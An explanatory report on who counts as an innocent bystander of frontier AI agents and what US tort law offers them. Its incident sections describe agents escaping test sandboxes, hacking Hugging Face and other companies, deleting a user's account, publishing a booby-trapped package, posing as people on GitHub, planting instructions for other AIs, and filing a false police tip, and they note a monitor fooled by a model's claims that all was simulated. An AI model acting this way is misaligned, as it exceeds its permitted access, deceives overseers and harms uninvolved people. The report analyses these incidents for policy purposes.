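# Duties to protect innocent bystanders from harm by frontier AI systems

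## Who is an innocent bystander of an AI system?

An innocent bystander of an AI system is, roughly, a person who is harmed by the system without having built, bought or used it. A familiar parallel is a pedestrian hit by a car, who can sue even though she has no contract with the driver or the carmaker. AI systems can harm bystanders too, because many of them now act on the internet as well as answer questions. They log in to accounts, change files, send messages and spend money, and some of those accounts and files belong to people who have never dealt with the company behind the system. What the company owes these people depends mostly on liability law, the rules on who must compensate whom after an injury.

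### Frontier AI systems and agents

Frontier AI systems are the most capable AI systems of their time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a paper by researchers at Oxford and other institutions, describes them as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. The list of frontier systems changes quickly. In May 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, gave GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 3 and Claude 3 as examples, and newer models have since overtaken all four.

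*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defines the model at the core of an AI system as "a complex mathematical function which maps inputs to outputs". A company first trains the model on a very large body of data, including much of the text on the internet, and then trains it further, partly on material from particular fields. Older commercial systems mostly ran on narrow models, which might drive a car or diagnose a disease but not both. The maker of a self-driving car can list the people its product might injure: passengers, other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Customers may use a general-purpose model in a hospital, a bank or a travel office, so its maker cannot list all the bystanders and others it might injure.

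An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes systems that can "achieve complex goals with limited direct supervision or instruction". A chatbot asked about flights gives an answer and leaves the booking to the user, while an agent can book the flight itself, and the user may never see the steps in between. According to Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), a layperson can now create an agent, give it a task and leave it to run with little oversight. According to Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), AI systems can take actions that nobody explicitly programmed and that neither their developers nor the businesses using them can entirely foresee. This creates a legal difficulty because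 it weakens the link between what a person intended and what the system did.

### Developer, deployer, user, outsider

The Fulcrum, a US news site, lists three groups who might be held responsible when AI causes harm. Developers build and train the model. Deployers are businesses that use it in their own products or operations. Users interact with the system or act on its results; an AI agent's user is whoever gives it the task. Anyone who belongs to none of these groups is an outsider to the system.

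One company can hold several of these roles. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who prompt their own company's model to write a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of computers. The company is the developer, the deployer and the user, and the owners of the computers are outsiders.

It can also be unclear whether a company is a developer or a deployer, since many businesses adapt a model before they sell a product that runs on it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, a summary of a bill on liability for AI products, counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a system as a developer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted model legislation under which routine fine-tuning (modest extra training for a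 particular purpose) does not count as a substantial alteration.

### A working definition

In this report, an innocent bystander is someone harmed by an AI system who did not develop it, buy it, knowingly use it or deliberately manipulate it into causing harm. Developers and customers (buyers and knowing users, including deployers) are excluded because they had some choice or bargaining power over the system, which a stranger lacks. This definition has no legal force, and statutes and bills use various wordings.

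Lawyers more often speak of "third parties". *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) uses that term for the people whom Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help to sue AI developers. The nearest published wording to the working definition is in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), where the law professor Gabriel Weil writes of people who have "no contractual or other market relationship with the system's operator". The two do not always give the same result. Weil's wording excludes a company that rents server space to the operator, even if the company neither bought nor used the AI system, because the rental is a market relationship. His wording also contains no test of malice.

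Because of the word "knowingly", people who deal with an AI system without realizing it still count as bystanders, such as a hotel clerk who answers an agent's emails thinking a person wrote them. "Maliciously" limits the last exclusion to people who meant harm. Someone who carelessly left a security gap that the agent used is still a bystander, although in most American states a victim's own carelessness can reduce the compensation. "It" means the system that did the harm, so someone who pays for a chatbot does not become a customer of every other product that runs on the same model.

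### An imaginary case: the travel agent and the medical record

The following case is imaginary, but an OpenAI agent did break into outside companies' systems in 2026 (Porcaro, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, 2026).

An engineering firm pays a travel-software company for an AI agent that books business trips. The agent runs on a frontier model that the software company buys access to from the model's developer. The firm's office manager tells the agent to arrange a trip to Ghana for an engineer, Robert Keller. The trip requires a yellow-fever certificate, and Keller's file has none. The agent finds an old message in the firm's mailbox from a clerk at Keller's clinic, who had carelessly included a staff password. It uses the password to log in to the clinic's records, finds two incomplete entries under "R. Keller", merges them and downloads a certificate.

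The second entry belongs to Ruth Keller, a retired teacher who has never heard of the firm. The merger deletes the note of her penicillin allergy, but the office manager only ever sees a confirmed booking. Weeks later, a doctor at the clinic prescribes penicillin, and Keller ends up in intensive care.

| Person or organisation | Bystander? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth Keller, the patient | Yes | She had no part in making, buying or using the agent, and she did not tamper with it. |
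| The clinic | Yes | The agent damaged its records. Its clerk was careless with a password, which is not malice. |
| The doctor | Yes, if the episode harms him | He relied on the clinic's records and never used the agent. |
| Robert Keller, the engineer | Depends on what he knew | He is a user if he knowingly gave the agent his details or instructions. If the office manager arranged everything without telling him, he is a bystander to any harm he suffers. |
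| The office manager | No | She gave the agent its task. |
| The engineering firm | No | It bought the service. |
| The travel-software company | No | It is the deployer, and it bought access to the model. |
| The model's developer and the staff who built the model | No | They made the system. |

Suppose instead that the agent went into the clinic's records because a stranger had planted hidden instructions on a hotel's web page. The stranger would be a malicious interferer, so he would not be a bystander even if the agent damaged his files too. Ruth Keller's status would stay the same, because the exclusion applies only to the person who interfered.

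### The legal terms

Ruth Keller has no contract with the firm, the software company or the developer, so any claim against them would most likely be in tort. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Each US state has its own tort law, which judges have built up mostly case by case and legislatures can change.

A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people one's conduct foreseeably endangers. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, describes it more loosely as an obligation to avoid causing foreseeable harm. The difference matters because a person can take reasonable care and still cause an accident.

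Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Ruth Keller has part of what she needs for a negligence claim if a reasonable travel-software company would have stopped its agent from using whatever passwords it found, and this company did not.

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm no matter how careful they were. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many jurisdictions is liable if the animal hurts anyone. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, uses the example of a neighbour whose dynamite sends rubble flying. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to extend strict liability to new activities.

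Proximate cause is the legal test of whether someone's conduct is connected closely enough to a harm for that person to be liable. Because the test depends largely on foreseeability, courts typically refuse compensation for injuries that the defendant could not have foreseen. They also tend to treat another person's unforeseeable misuse of a product as an "intervening cause" that frees the maker from liability. A lawyer for the developer would bring up the software company's settings, a stray password and a doctor's prescription, which all came between the model's training and Ruth Keller's allergic reaction.

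### Bystander status, duty and payment

Three questions about Ruth Keller are easily confused but need separate answers: whether she is a bystander, whether anyone owed her a duty, and who must pay for her time in hospital.

She is a bystander because she had no role, and her status depends on nothing else. Being a bystander does not by itself entitle her to any money.

The legal duty of care protects many people besides bystanders. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, tort law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and a company owes this duty to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. That can include its own customers, although a contract may sometimes limit what it owes them. A bystander, meanwhile, may suffer a kind of harm for which the duty is weak. If a pharmacist had spotted the mistake, and Ruth Keller had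 suffered only a bad fright and the cost of new allergy tests, she would still have been a bystander, but her claim would have been much more doubtful, because tort law protects people less fully against emotional and purely financial harm than against physical injury. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty where a model causes such harm by behaving in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Breaking into a clinic's records would plausibly qualify.

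Even if someone owed an injured bystander a duty, she may find that nobody has to compensate her. In a negligence case, she has to prove a duty, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. Weil shows how a claim can fail on breach when an AI agent causes the harm. A user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends out phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or personal details), steals identities and covers its tracks. The user could not have prevented or discovered this by taking reasonable care. The victims would have to prove that the developer omitted a specific precaution that would have stopped the fraud, which may be impossible. The European think tank interface likewise warns that it can be hard to say whether the developer, the user "or anyone at all" should answer for harm that neither intended nor reasonably foresaw.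 If nobody is liable, the victim bears the loss. Under strict liability she would not have to prove a breach, but she would still have to prove what caused her injury.

The party who pays need not be the one who made the mistake, either. If the office manager used the agent carelessly, the firm would ordinarily be liable as her employer, and its insurer might pay the damages.

People outside the working definition can also have legal rights. The engineering firm can sue the software company for breach of contract, within the contract's limits, if the agent did not perform as promised. A private customer may have a claim under consumer law, for instance if the seller made misleading statements about the product. If Robert Keller were injured while doing his job, he could usually claim workers' compensation, the American insurance scheme that pays injured employees without proof that the employer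 was at fault. A bill on AI liability in the U.S. Congress does not distinguish bystanders from other claimants and defines a claimant as "any person" who brings a liability action. In Europe, a product liability directive due to apply from December 2026 will make it easier for people to seek compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

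Bystanders may have contracts too, but with other parties. Ruth Keller is the clinic's patient, and she may have a claim against the clinic for leaking a password or against the doctor for failing to ask about allergies. A commenter on Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter, argues more broadly that contracts can help with some harms to third parties, and that it is unclear why harm to "truly uninvolved bystanders" should be such an urgent problem. The commenter accepts that contracts do not deal with some of these harms, including catastrophes. Contracts would help Keller only if the clinic or the doctor had been at fault. If the agent had got in through a flaw that no clinic could have known about, and the doctor had asked every question he should have, she would have to claim against the firm, the software company or the developer, and she has no contract with any of them.

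## Have frontier AI systems already harmed outsiders?

Yes. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that their models had broken into the systems of companies that had no part in building or using the models. The break-ins happened during tests run by the developers or their contractors. The victims lost data, passwords and staff time, but nobody appears to have been physically injured.

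### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the computers behind it.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public, and a research model that only a few employees used. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to see what the models could do without them. It ran the tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from everything else. The agents were supposed to have no direct internet access and to fetch software only through an internal store.

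From 8 July, agents assigned to solve hacking exercises used a previously unknown flaw in the software store to reach the internet. Agents in several test runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and attacked it, though nobody had told them to. They found passwords and access keys that some of the site's users had left exposed online, logged in with them, and used weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to get further in. They also left notes for one another in the software store, so a password that one agent found was available to the rest.

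The break-in lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. In under 13 hours the agents went from running commands on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private collections of source code and took passwords for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging system. They also copied a large private file from one user's account, and took a private archive, encrypted it and uploaded it to a public part of the site.

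Hugging Face noticed the activity before OpenAI did, when its AI-based monitoring software flagged it, and went public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The company did not know whose model was behind it. It had found no tampering with public models or datasets, but its staff still had to close the flaws, rebuild machines, replace passwords and analyse more than 17,000 logged events. They first tried commercial AI models for the analysis, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

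On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own network. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored with another service, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI therefore learned of its role nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. It told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

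OpenAI had earlier warnings. Around 26 May one of its teams saw an agent get onto the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call responders advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the software store. OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the flaws it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents got out through a different flaw. OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of the early signals. A lawyer for an injured company would cite these dates to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in.

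In an update on 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had used exposed passwords to enter four accounts at four other services. They passed internet traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read the remaining two. The agents also took over an application that a customer was hosting with Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

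Hugging Face fits the working definition of an innocent bystander because it did not build, buy or knowingly use the agents that attacked it. It might not count under Gabriel Weil's wording, because OpenAI was its customer and so the two companies had a market relationship. The people whose files and passwords the agents took are also bystanders, including those who had carelessly left a password exposed.

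### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to review 141,006 runs of its own tests. Anthropic found that Claude had broken into three organisations, and reported this on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, it found a fourth case while collecting records for an outside reviewer, and published it on 9 September.

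All four cases began with a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. Irregular, a company that Anthropic pays to help with testing, had built the environment. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

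The most serious damage was to a real company whose name nearly matched a fictional target's. Claude Opus 4.7 had spent about 1,800 steps attacking the fictional company without success when it came across the real one. Over four runs, it took passwords and reached a company database containing several hundred rows. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude downloaded the email addresses of the company's users, noted in its written reasoning that they were real people, read their chat histories and apparently deleted one user's account. Both the company and that user are bystanders. The user's position is quite close to Ruth Keller's, since an agent working on someone else's task deleted a record belonging to a person uninvolved in it.

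In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install their software, to get its fictional target to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it tried to find money for a phone number so that it could register the address. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of these companies leaked its passwords in the process, and Claude used them to get into the company's live database. Inspecting suspicious software is risky, but the company had not chosen to deal with Claude, so it is still a bystander.

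The bystanders in the other two cases seem to have suffered less damage. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded the company was real. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but another configuration error prevented this, and seven more attempts also failed. It then entered an outsider's computer, collected passwords, changed settings and read one person's private information.

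In July Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It withdrew that judgment in September. After a longer study, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

The researchers also tested whether clearer instructions would have helped. When they replayed the Opus 4.7 case from points during the attack, Claude kept engaging with the real company's systems in about 69% of replays. The figure fell to about 23% with a notice from the company that access was not permitted, and to zero with an explicit prohibition from the operator. A similar instruction worked less reliably on Mythos 5, which stopped 90% of the time if the instruction was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the instruction had come three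 turns earlier. A one-line instruction might therefore have protected the first company, but it would have been a weak safeguard for the second.

OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that they ran these tests without the protections on their commercial products. Anthropic later tested several of those protections against the first three cases. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells, would have blocked all three, and a system for stopping dangerous actions by its coding agents would have blocked two. A monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. These results suggest that ordinary customers' agents are less likely to hack outsiders than the agents in the tests were.

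### Meta, Google and the British government

Meta confirmed a similar break-in on 5 August, in which its Muse Spark model exploited a security flaw at another company during a hacking test. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Meta's explanation that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let the model onto the internet. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that configuration errors let Meta's and Anthropic's models out, whereas OpenAI's agent found its own way out.

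Meta did not name the company or describe the damage. Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, on the radio network NPR. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full account. The company that Muse Spark entered looks like a bystander, but readers cannot judge from Meta's statement how badly it was harmed.

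OpenAI disclosed another case of its own on 4 August. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Irregular found that OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company in the test. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, also during testing.

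Agents have also caused trouble in government tests. In late July, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that measures what frontier models can do, gave agents hacking exercises with the developers' filters switched off. It deliberately allowed them internet access, because a human attacker would have it. Over 122 attempts at two exercises, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, although Axios notes that the researchers traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours.

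The agents set up fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to trick the people who maintain software projects there. They also sent deceptive emails and planted hidden instructions meant for other AI systems. In *Incident Report*, Willison (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that these attempts failed and, as far as it knew, caused no real-world harm. The programmers had no role in the test, and some may not have known they were dealing with an AI. If they had been harmed, they would count as bystanders.

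### A false murder tip

Hacking tests are unusual because the tester tells the model to attack something. The next case began with a much more ordinary task.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic sells to businesses, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of those pages had a form for tips about the killing. Claude filled it in as a possible witness, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

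According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit it from sending forms. Whoever wrote the list had evidently considered strangers, but had not anticipated that sending a form could result in a false police tip.

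The tip did little damage, mainly by luck. It was flagged as spam, and the police did not investigate it. Anthropic found it in its own logs only on 28 September, more than ten weeks after Claude sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). When the incident became public on 9 October, the police criticised the company for the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police department is a bystander that ended up with a false statement in its files. If detectives had believed the tip, the harm could have spread to the victim's family or to an innocent person living on that street.

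The tip was one of several episodes in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around restrictions to reach data that required payment or an access key. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Claude also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude filed one in May and 19 in August, and that officials had processed none of them when the problem became known.

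Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the visa forms and, as things turned out, for the tip. The company still cut off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

### A gym class and a deleted database

Some cases come from ordinary use rather than tests. In Australia, an AI agent reportedly displaced a stranger from a gym class while doing a job for its user. The stranger fits the definition as well as Hugging Face does, because someone else's agent took something from a person who had no say, although the loss was hardly an injury and far too small to justify a lawsuit.

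PocketOS, a software company, suffered a heavier loss when an AI agent it was using deleted its data. But PocketOS was a customer that had chosen to use the agent, so it is not a bystander, whatever claims it may have under its contracts.

PocketOS's own clients are harder to classify. They had bought its software, but had not necessarily bought or used the agent that deleted the data. Under the working definition, a client who lost records and did not know that an AI agent could access them would be a bystander, while a client who had knowingly given the agent work through PocketOS's software would be a user. Weil's wording would exclude both because they had contracts with PocketOS, the agent's operator. Those contracts might also give them a claim against PocketOS that is simpler than any claim against the model's developer.

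### Late discoveries and missing cases

Several months could pass between an incident and its discovery. The table lists the dates that the testers have published.

| Incident | When it happened (2026) | When the tester learned of it | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face |
| Claude's first three disclosed break-ins | From April | 24 July | Anthropic |
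| Claude's fourth disclosed break-in | January | August | Anthropic |
| British government tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | AISI |
| False murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic |

Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, caught the intruder itself. But when Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations from its July report, it reached only two, and it wrote that neither had detected the activity. A company that does not know about a break-in cannot warn its users or sue. Most of what the public knows therefore depends on whether developers search their own records and publish what they find.

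Searches can miss incidents, as when Anthropic overlooked the January case in its review of 141,006 runs. In a second search, of about 481 million records, it found no further incidents as serious as the first four. The police tip came to light later that month, although Anthropic considers it much less severe.

Companies also differ in how much they disclose. On 29 July Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page account with the short update from OpenAI, whose models had done the damage. OpenAI later published a detailed technical report. Meta's first statement did not name the victim. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names it is hard for a journalist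 or a court to check Anthropic's account against the victims'.

Some outside checks exist. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the research group Redwood Research examined the behaviour of OpenAI's models. METR also agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four break-ins, with access to staff and internal records. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure obligations covering tests of frontier models. After the October disclosures, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reported that White House officials had told AI companies to notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models.

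None of this evidence shows how often frontier AI systems harm outsiders. Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The British tests produced 19 unauthorised actions in 122 attempts. The figures are so far apart because they count different things under different conditions. Both come from hacking exercises with safeguards removed, so neither measures how often the agents that businesses and individuals use every day harm outsiders.

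Physical injuries may be especially hard to trace to an AI system. The incidents above left traces in computer logs, which investigators could follow because they already suspected a break-in. In the imaginary case of Ruth Keller, the doctors would see an allergic reaction and a medical record that listed no allergy. They would probably suspect a clerical error and have little reason to ask whether a stranger's AI travel agent had accessed the file.

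## Why are customers and developers left out?

The working definition leaves out customers and developers because they have other ways to protect themselves. Customers can refuse the product, bargain over its terms or switch to a rival, and they get something in return for the risk. Developers build the system and decide when to release it. Ruth Keller, the patient whose allergy note the travel agent deleted, could do none of this. These reasons apply well to companies, but less well to children, employees and people who click "sign up" without reading the terms. Customers and developers can still suffer serious harm from an AI system, and they keep whatever legal claims they have.

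### What customers can do

The engineering firm that bought the travel agent had several chances to limit its risk. It could have asked which accounts the agent could open, insisted on a clause covering the cost of mistakes, bought insurance, or kept booking flights by hand. It could also cancel if the agent performed badly. In return for accepting the remaining risk, the firm saved some of its office manager's time.

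Weil argues that the threat of losing customers gives AI companies some reason to protect them. He accepts that this pressure is imperfect, particularly when a harm is hard to detect or switching suppliers is expensive. Bystanders exert no such pressure because they have no business to withdraw.

Customers also influence how much damage a system does. Herbosch describes a doctor who chooses an AI tool to analyse patients' scans. She can check its output closely or rely on it blindly, so the law has a reason to leave her with some of the loss when she is careless. Her patient may not know that an AI was involved. Herbosch also imagines a cyclist who is hit by a semi-autonomous car and has no idea what software it runs. Making the patient or the cyclist bear the loss would not prevent future accidents, because neither could have acted differently.

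The argument also has a moral version. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) suggests that users who make an informed choice between agents take on some responsibility for the risk. Someone who picks an aggressive AI investment adviser over a cautious one, knowing the record of each, has less reason to complain if they lose money. For everyone else, the paper cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Ruth Keller seems to have gained no such advantage from a stranger's trip to Ghana.

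### A precaution that the market would not buy

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. An example with invented numbers shows why it matters here.

A developer is considering a $10 million monitoring system that would stop its agents from using passwords they happen to find. The monitor would save users $4 million in losses and strangers $9 million. Buying it would benefit society overall, since it would prevent $13 million of harm at a cost of $10 million.

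Users who understood the danger would pay up to $4 million more for the safer agent. Strangers would pay nothing, so the developer would lose $6 million by adding the monitor, and a rival that skipped it could charge less. If the developer had to compensate strangers, the monitor would also save it $9 million in damages, leaving the developer $3 million better off.

The result depends on both sources of pressure, as the table shows.

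| Situation | Extra revenue from users | Damages to strangers avoided | Does the $10 million monitor pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market pressure only | $4 million | $0 | No, it loses $6 million |
| Market pressure and full liability to strangers | $4 million | $9 million | Yes, it gains $3 million |
| The same, but strangers recover only half their losses | $4 million | $4.5 million | No, it loses $1.5 million |
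| Full liability to strangers, but users do not notice the danger | $0 | $9 million | No, it loses $1 million |

If users pay the full $4 million, the monitor pays for itself only if strangers recover at least two-thirds of their losses. They may recover less, since some victims never notice the harm, like two of the organisations that Claude broke into. The last row shows that liability to strangers alone would not pay for this monitor, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on customers to look after themselves.

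The strangers could pool their money to pay the developer the missing $6 million only if they knew in advance that they were going to be victims and could find one another. Herbosch doubts that private bargaining would work even between developers and the businesses that use their agents, because agents are so unpredictable.

Herbosch also points out that AI systems can give strangers benefits that nobody pays for, such as fewer road accidents. A developer that paid for all the harm but earned nothing from those benefits might invest too little in a useful product. He suggests that subsidies or insurance schemes could cover part of the cost, so that victims would not have to.

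### Why developers are left out

A developer chooses how to train a model, which tests to run and when to release it. The developer also collects the revenue and can set its prices to cover the losses it expects. If a developer's agent wrecks the developer's own servers, it has nobody else to claim from unless a supplier or customer was at fault.

A developer's employees do not own the company, and most have little say over what it releases. If they are hurt at work, though, they can usually claim workers' compensation. In exchange, they generally give up the right to sue their employer for negligence.

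Excluding developers makes sense for the company and the people who run it, but it is hard to defend for an engineer harmed in her private life. Suppose an engineer who helped train the model behind the travel agent is also a patient at Ruth Keller's clinic, and the agent deletes her allergy note as well. Workers' compensation would not help her, because the injury has nothing to do with her job. The working definition excludes her because she helped develop the system, yet she had no more control over the agent that day than Keller did. In a lawsuit, what she had done to cause her own injury would matter more than her job title. A cleaner at the developer's office still counts as a bystander, because she did not develop anything.

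### Roots in the law of dangerous activities

American courts have traditionally refused compensation to people who knowingly accepted a danger, a rule known as assumption of risk. *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (Simons, 2009) describes how the rule applied to strict liability claims over wild animals and activities such as blasting. Accepting the risk defeated the claim, though a victim's ordinary carelessness usually had no effect on it.

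The Restatement (Third) of Torts is a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it but do not have to. It drops the old rule of assumption of risk and instead compares the fault of the two sides. Simons still finds a "ghost" of the old rule in section 24(a), which says that people cannot rely on strict liability if they were hurt after approaching a dangerous animal or activity to get some benefit from it.

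The official commentary includes these examples. A zoo is strictly liable if an escaped animal injures a neighbour, but a visitor who came to see the animals would have to prove negligence. Some states hold airlines strictly liable for crash damage on the ground, but passengers need to show that the airline was at fault. A homeowner who orders blasting on her own land has no strict liability claim if it cracks her walls, and neither does a vet injured by a dangerous dog he is paid to treat.

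The engineering firm is like a passenger, and Ruth Keller is like a person on the ground. The analogy supports only a modest difference in how the law treats them. Section 24 would still let the firm sue for negligence, and it matters only for activities that already carry strict liability. Whether running a frontier AI system should carry strict liability is a separate dispute.

Section 24 and the working definition also differ slightly in whom they exclude. The security companies that ran Claude's booby-trapped software package count as bystanders under the working definition. But inspecting suspicious software is their business, so they look rather like the vet with the dangerous dog, and a defendant could argue that the companies should have to prove negligence.

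### Fletcher's argument about shared risks

The legal scholar George Fletcher offered a moral explanation for much of this law in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). He argued that a victim has a right to compensation for harm from a risk "greater in degree and different in order" from any she imposes on the defendant. He called such risks nonreciprocal.

Fletcher's clearest example is also about aircraft. A pilot endangers the people living under the flight path, who pose no comparable danger to the pilot. Two pilots flying near each other create roughly equal danger, so if they collide, one must prove that the other was negligent in flying or maintaining a plane. Fletcher applied the same reasoning to roads: "If we all drive, we must suffer the costs of ordinary driving."

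He used it to explain *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mine owner won even though the reservoir's owner had not personally been careless. Fletcher thought the result would have been different in textile country, where many neighbours had their own dams and reservoirs and threatened each other with flooding.

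Fletcher thought courts should look only at the two parties, so under his theory a developer could not defeat Ruth Keller's claim by pointing to how useful its agents are to society. But he also allowed for excuses, for instance when the defendant could not have known about the risk. A developer surprised by its own model's behavior might try to use this excuse.

Fletcher's theory easily covers Keller, since she poses no danger to the developer or the firm. It explains less well why customers are left out. The engineering firm poses no real danger to the developer either, so the risk it faces is also nonreciprocal. Distinguishing the firm from Keller requires going back to consent or benefit.

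Benefit is hard to define, however. Simons notes that blasting arguably benefits everyone by making buildings cheaper. A developer could similarly claim that Keller gains from an economy in which AI makes travel and medicine cheaper. If such remote gains counted, no one would qualify as a stranger. Section 24 largely avoids this problem because its test is whether the victim approached the danger for a benefit, which Keller did not do.

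Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects Fletcher's principle altogether, finding no convincing moral basis for it. Slavny argues that it matters more how far each side could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. Keller has a strong claim on both grounds, so the case for protecting her does not depend on Fletcher being right.

### Could contracts protect strangers?

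Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks contracts should govern much of what others would leave to tort law. In the second part of an essay on AI liability, he proposes that AI systems could negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent. The terms would depend on how dangerous the use is, so a hospital might get less generous cover than a florist. The contract could include an estimate of the likely harm to outsiders and provide for compensating them. In return, AI companies would get a shield against tort claims.

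Two readers objected to Ball's argument in the comments on Hyperdimensional. One, whom the other calls Cullen, argued that Ball had answered the wrong question. In Cullen's view, contracts can settle matters between a developer and its customer, but the main dispute is about a careless developer who injures a stranger with whom it has no contract. Somebody has to bear that loss, and leaving it with the victim is also a policy choice. The developer could have spent more on safety, while the victim had no way to prevent the harm.

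Ball replied that people worried about AI safety concentrate on harm to third parties at the expense of nearly everything else. He suspected that, apart from catastrophes, the cases contracts cannot handle were relatively rare, and he doubted that the threat of lawsuits makes companies more careful. The second reader was content to let contract law deal with harm to users. He was more concerned about systems that harm strangers in ways their users could not have foreseen, and about users who misuse a system and cannot afford to pay.

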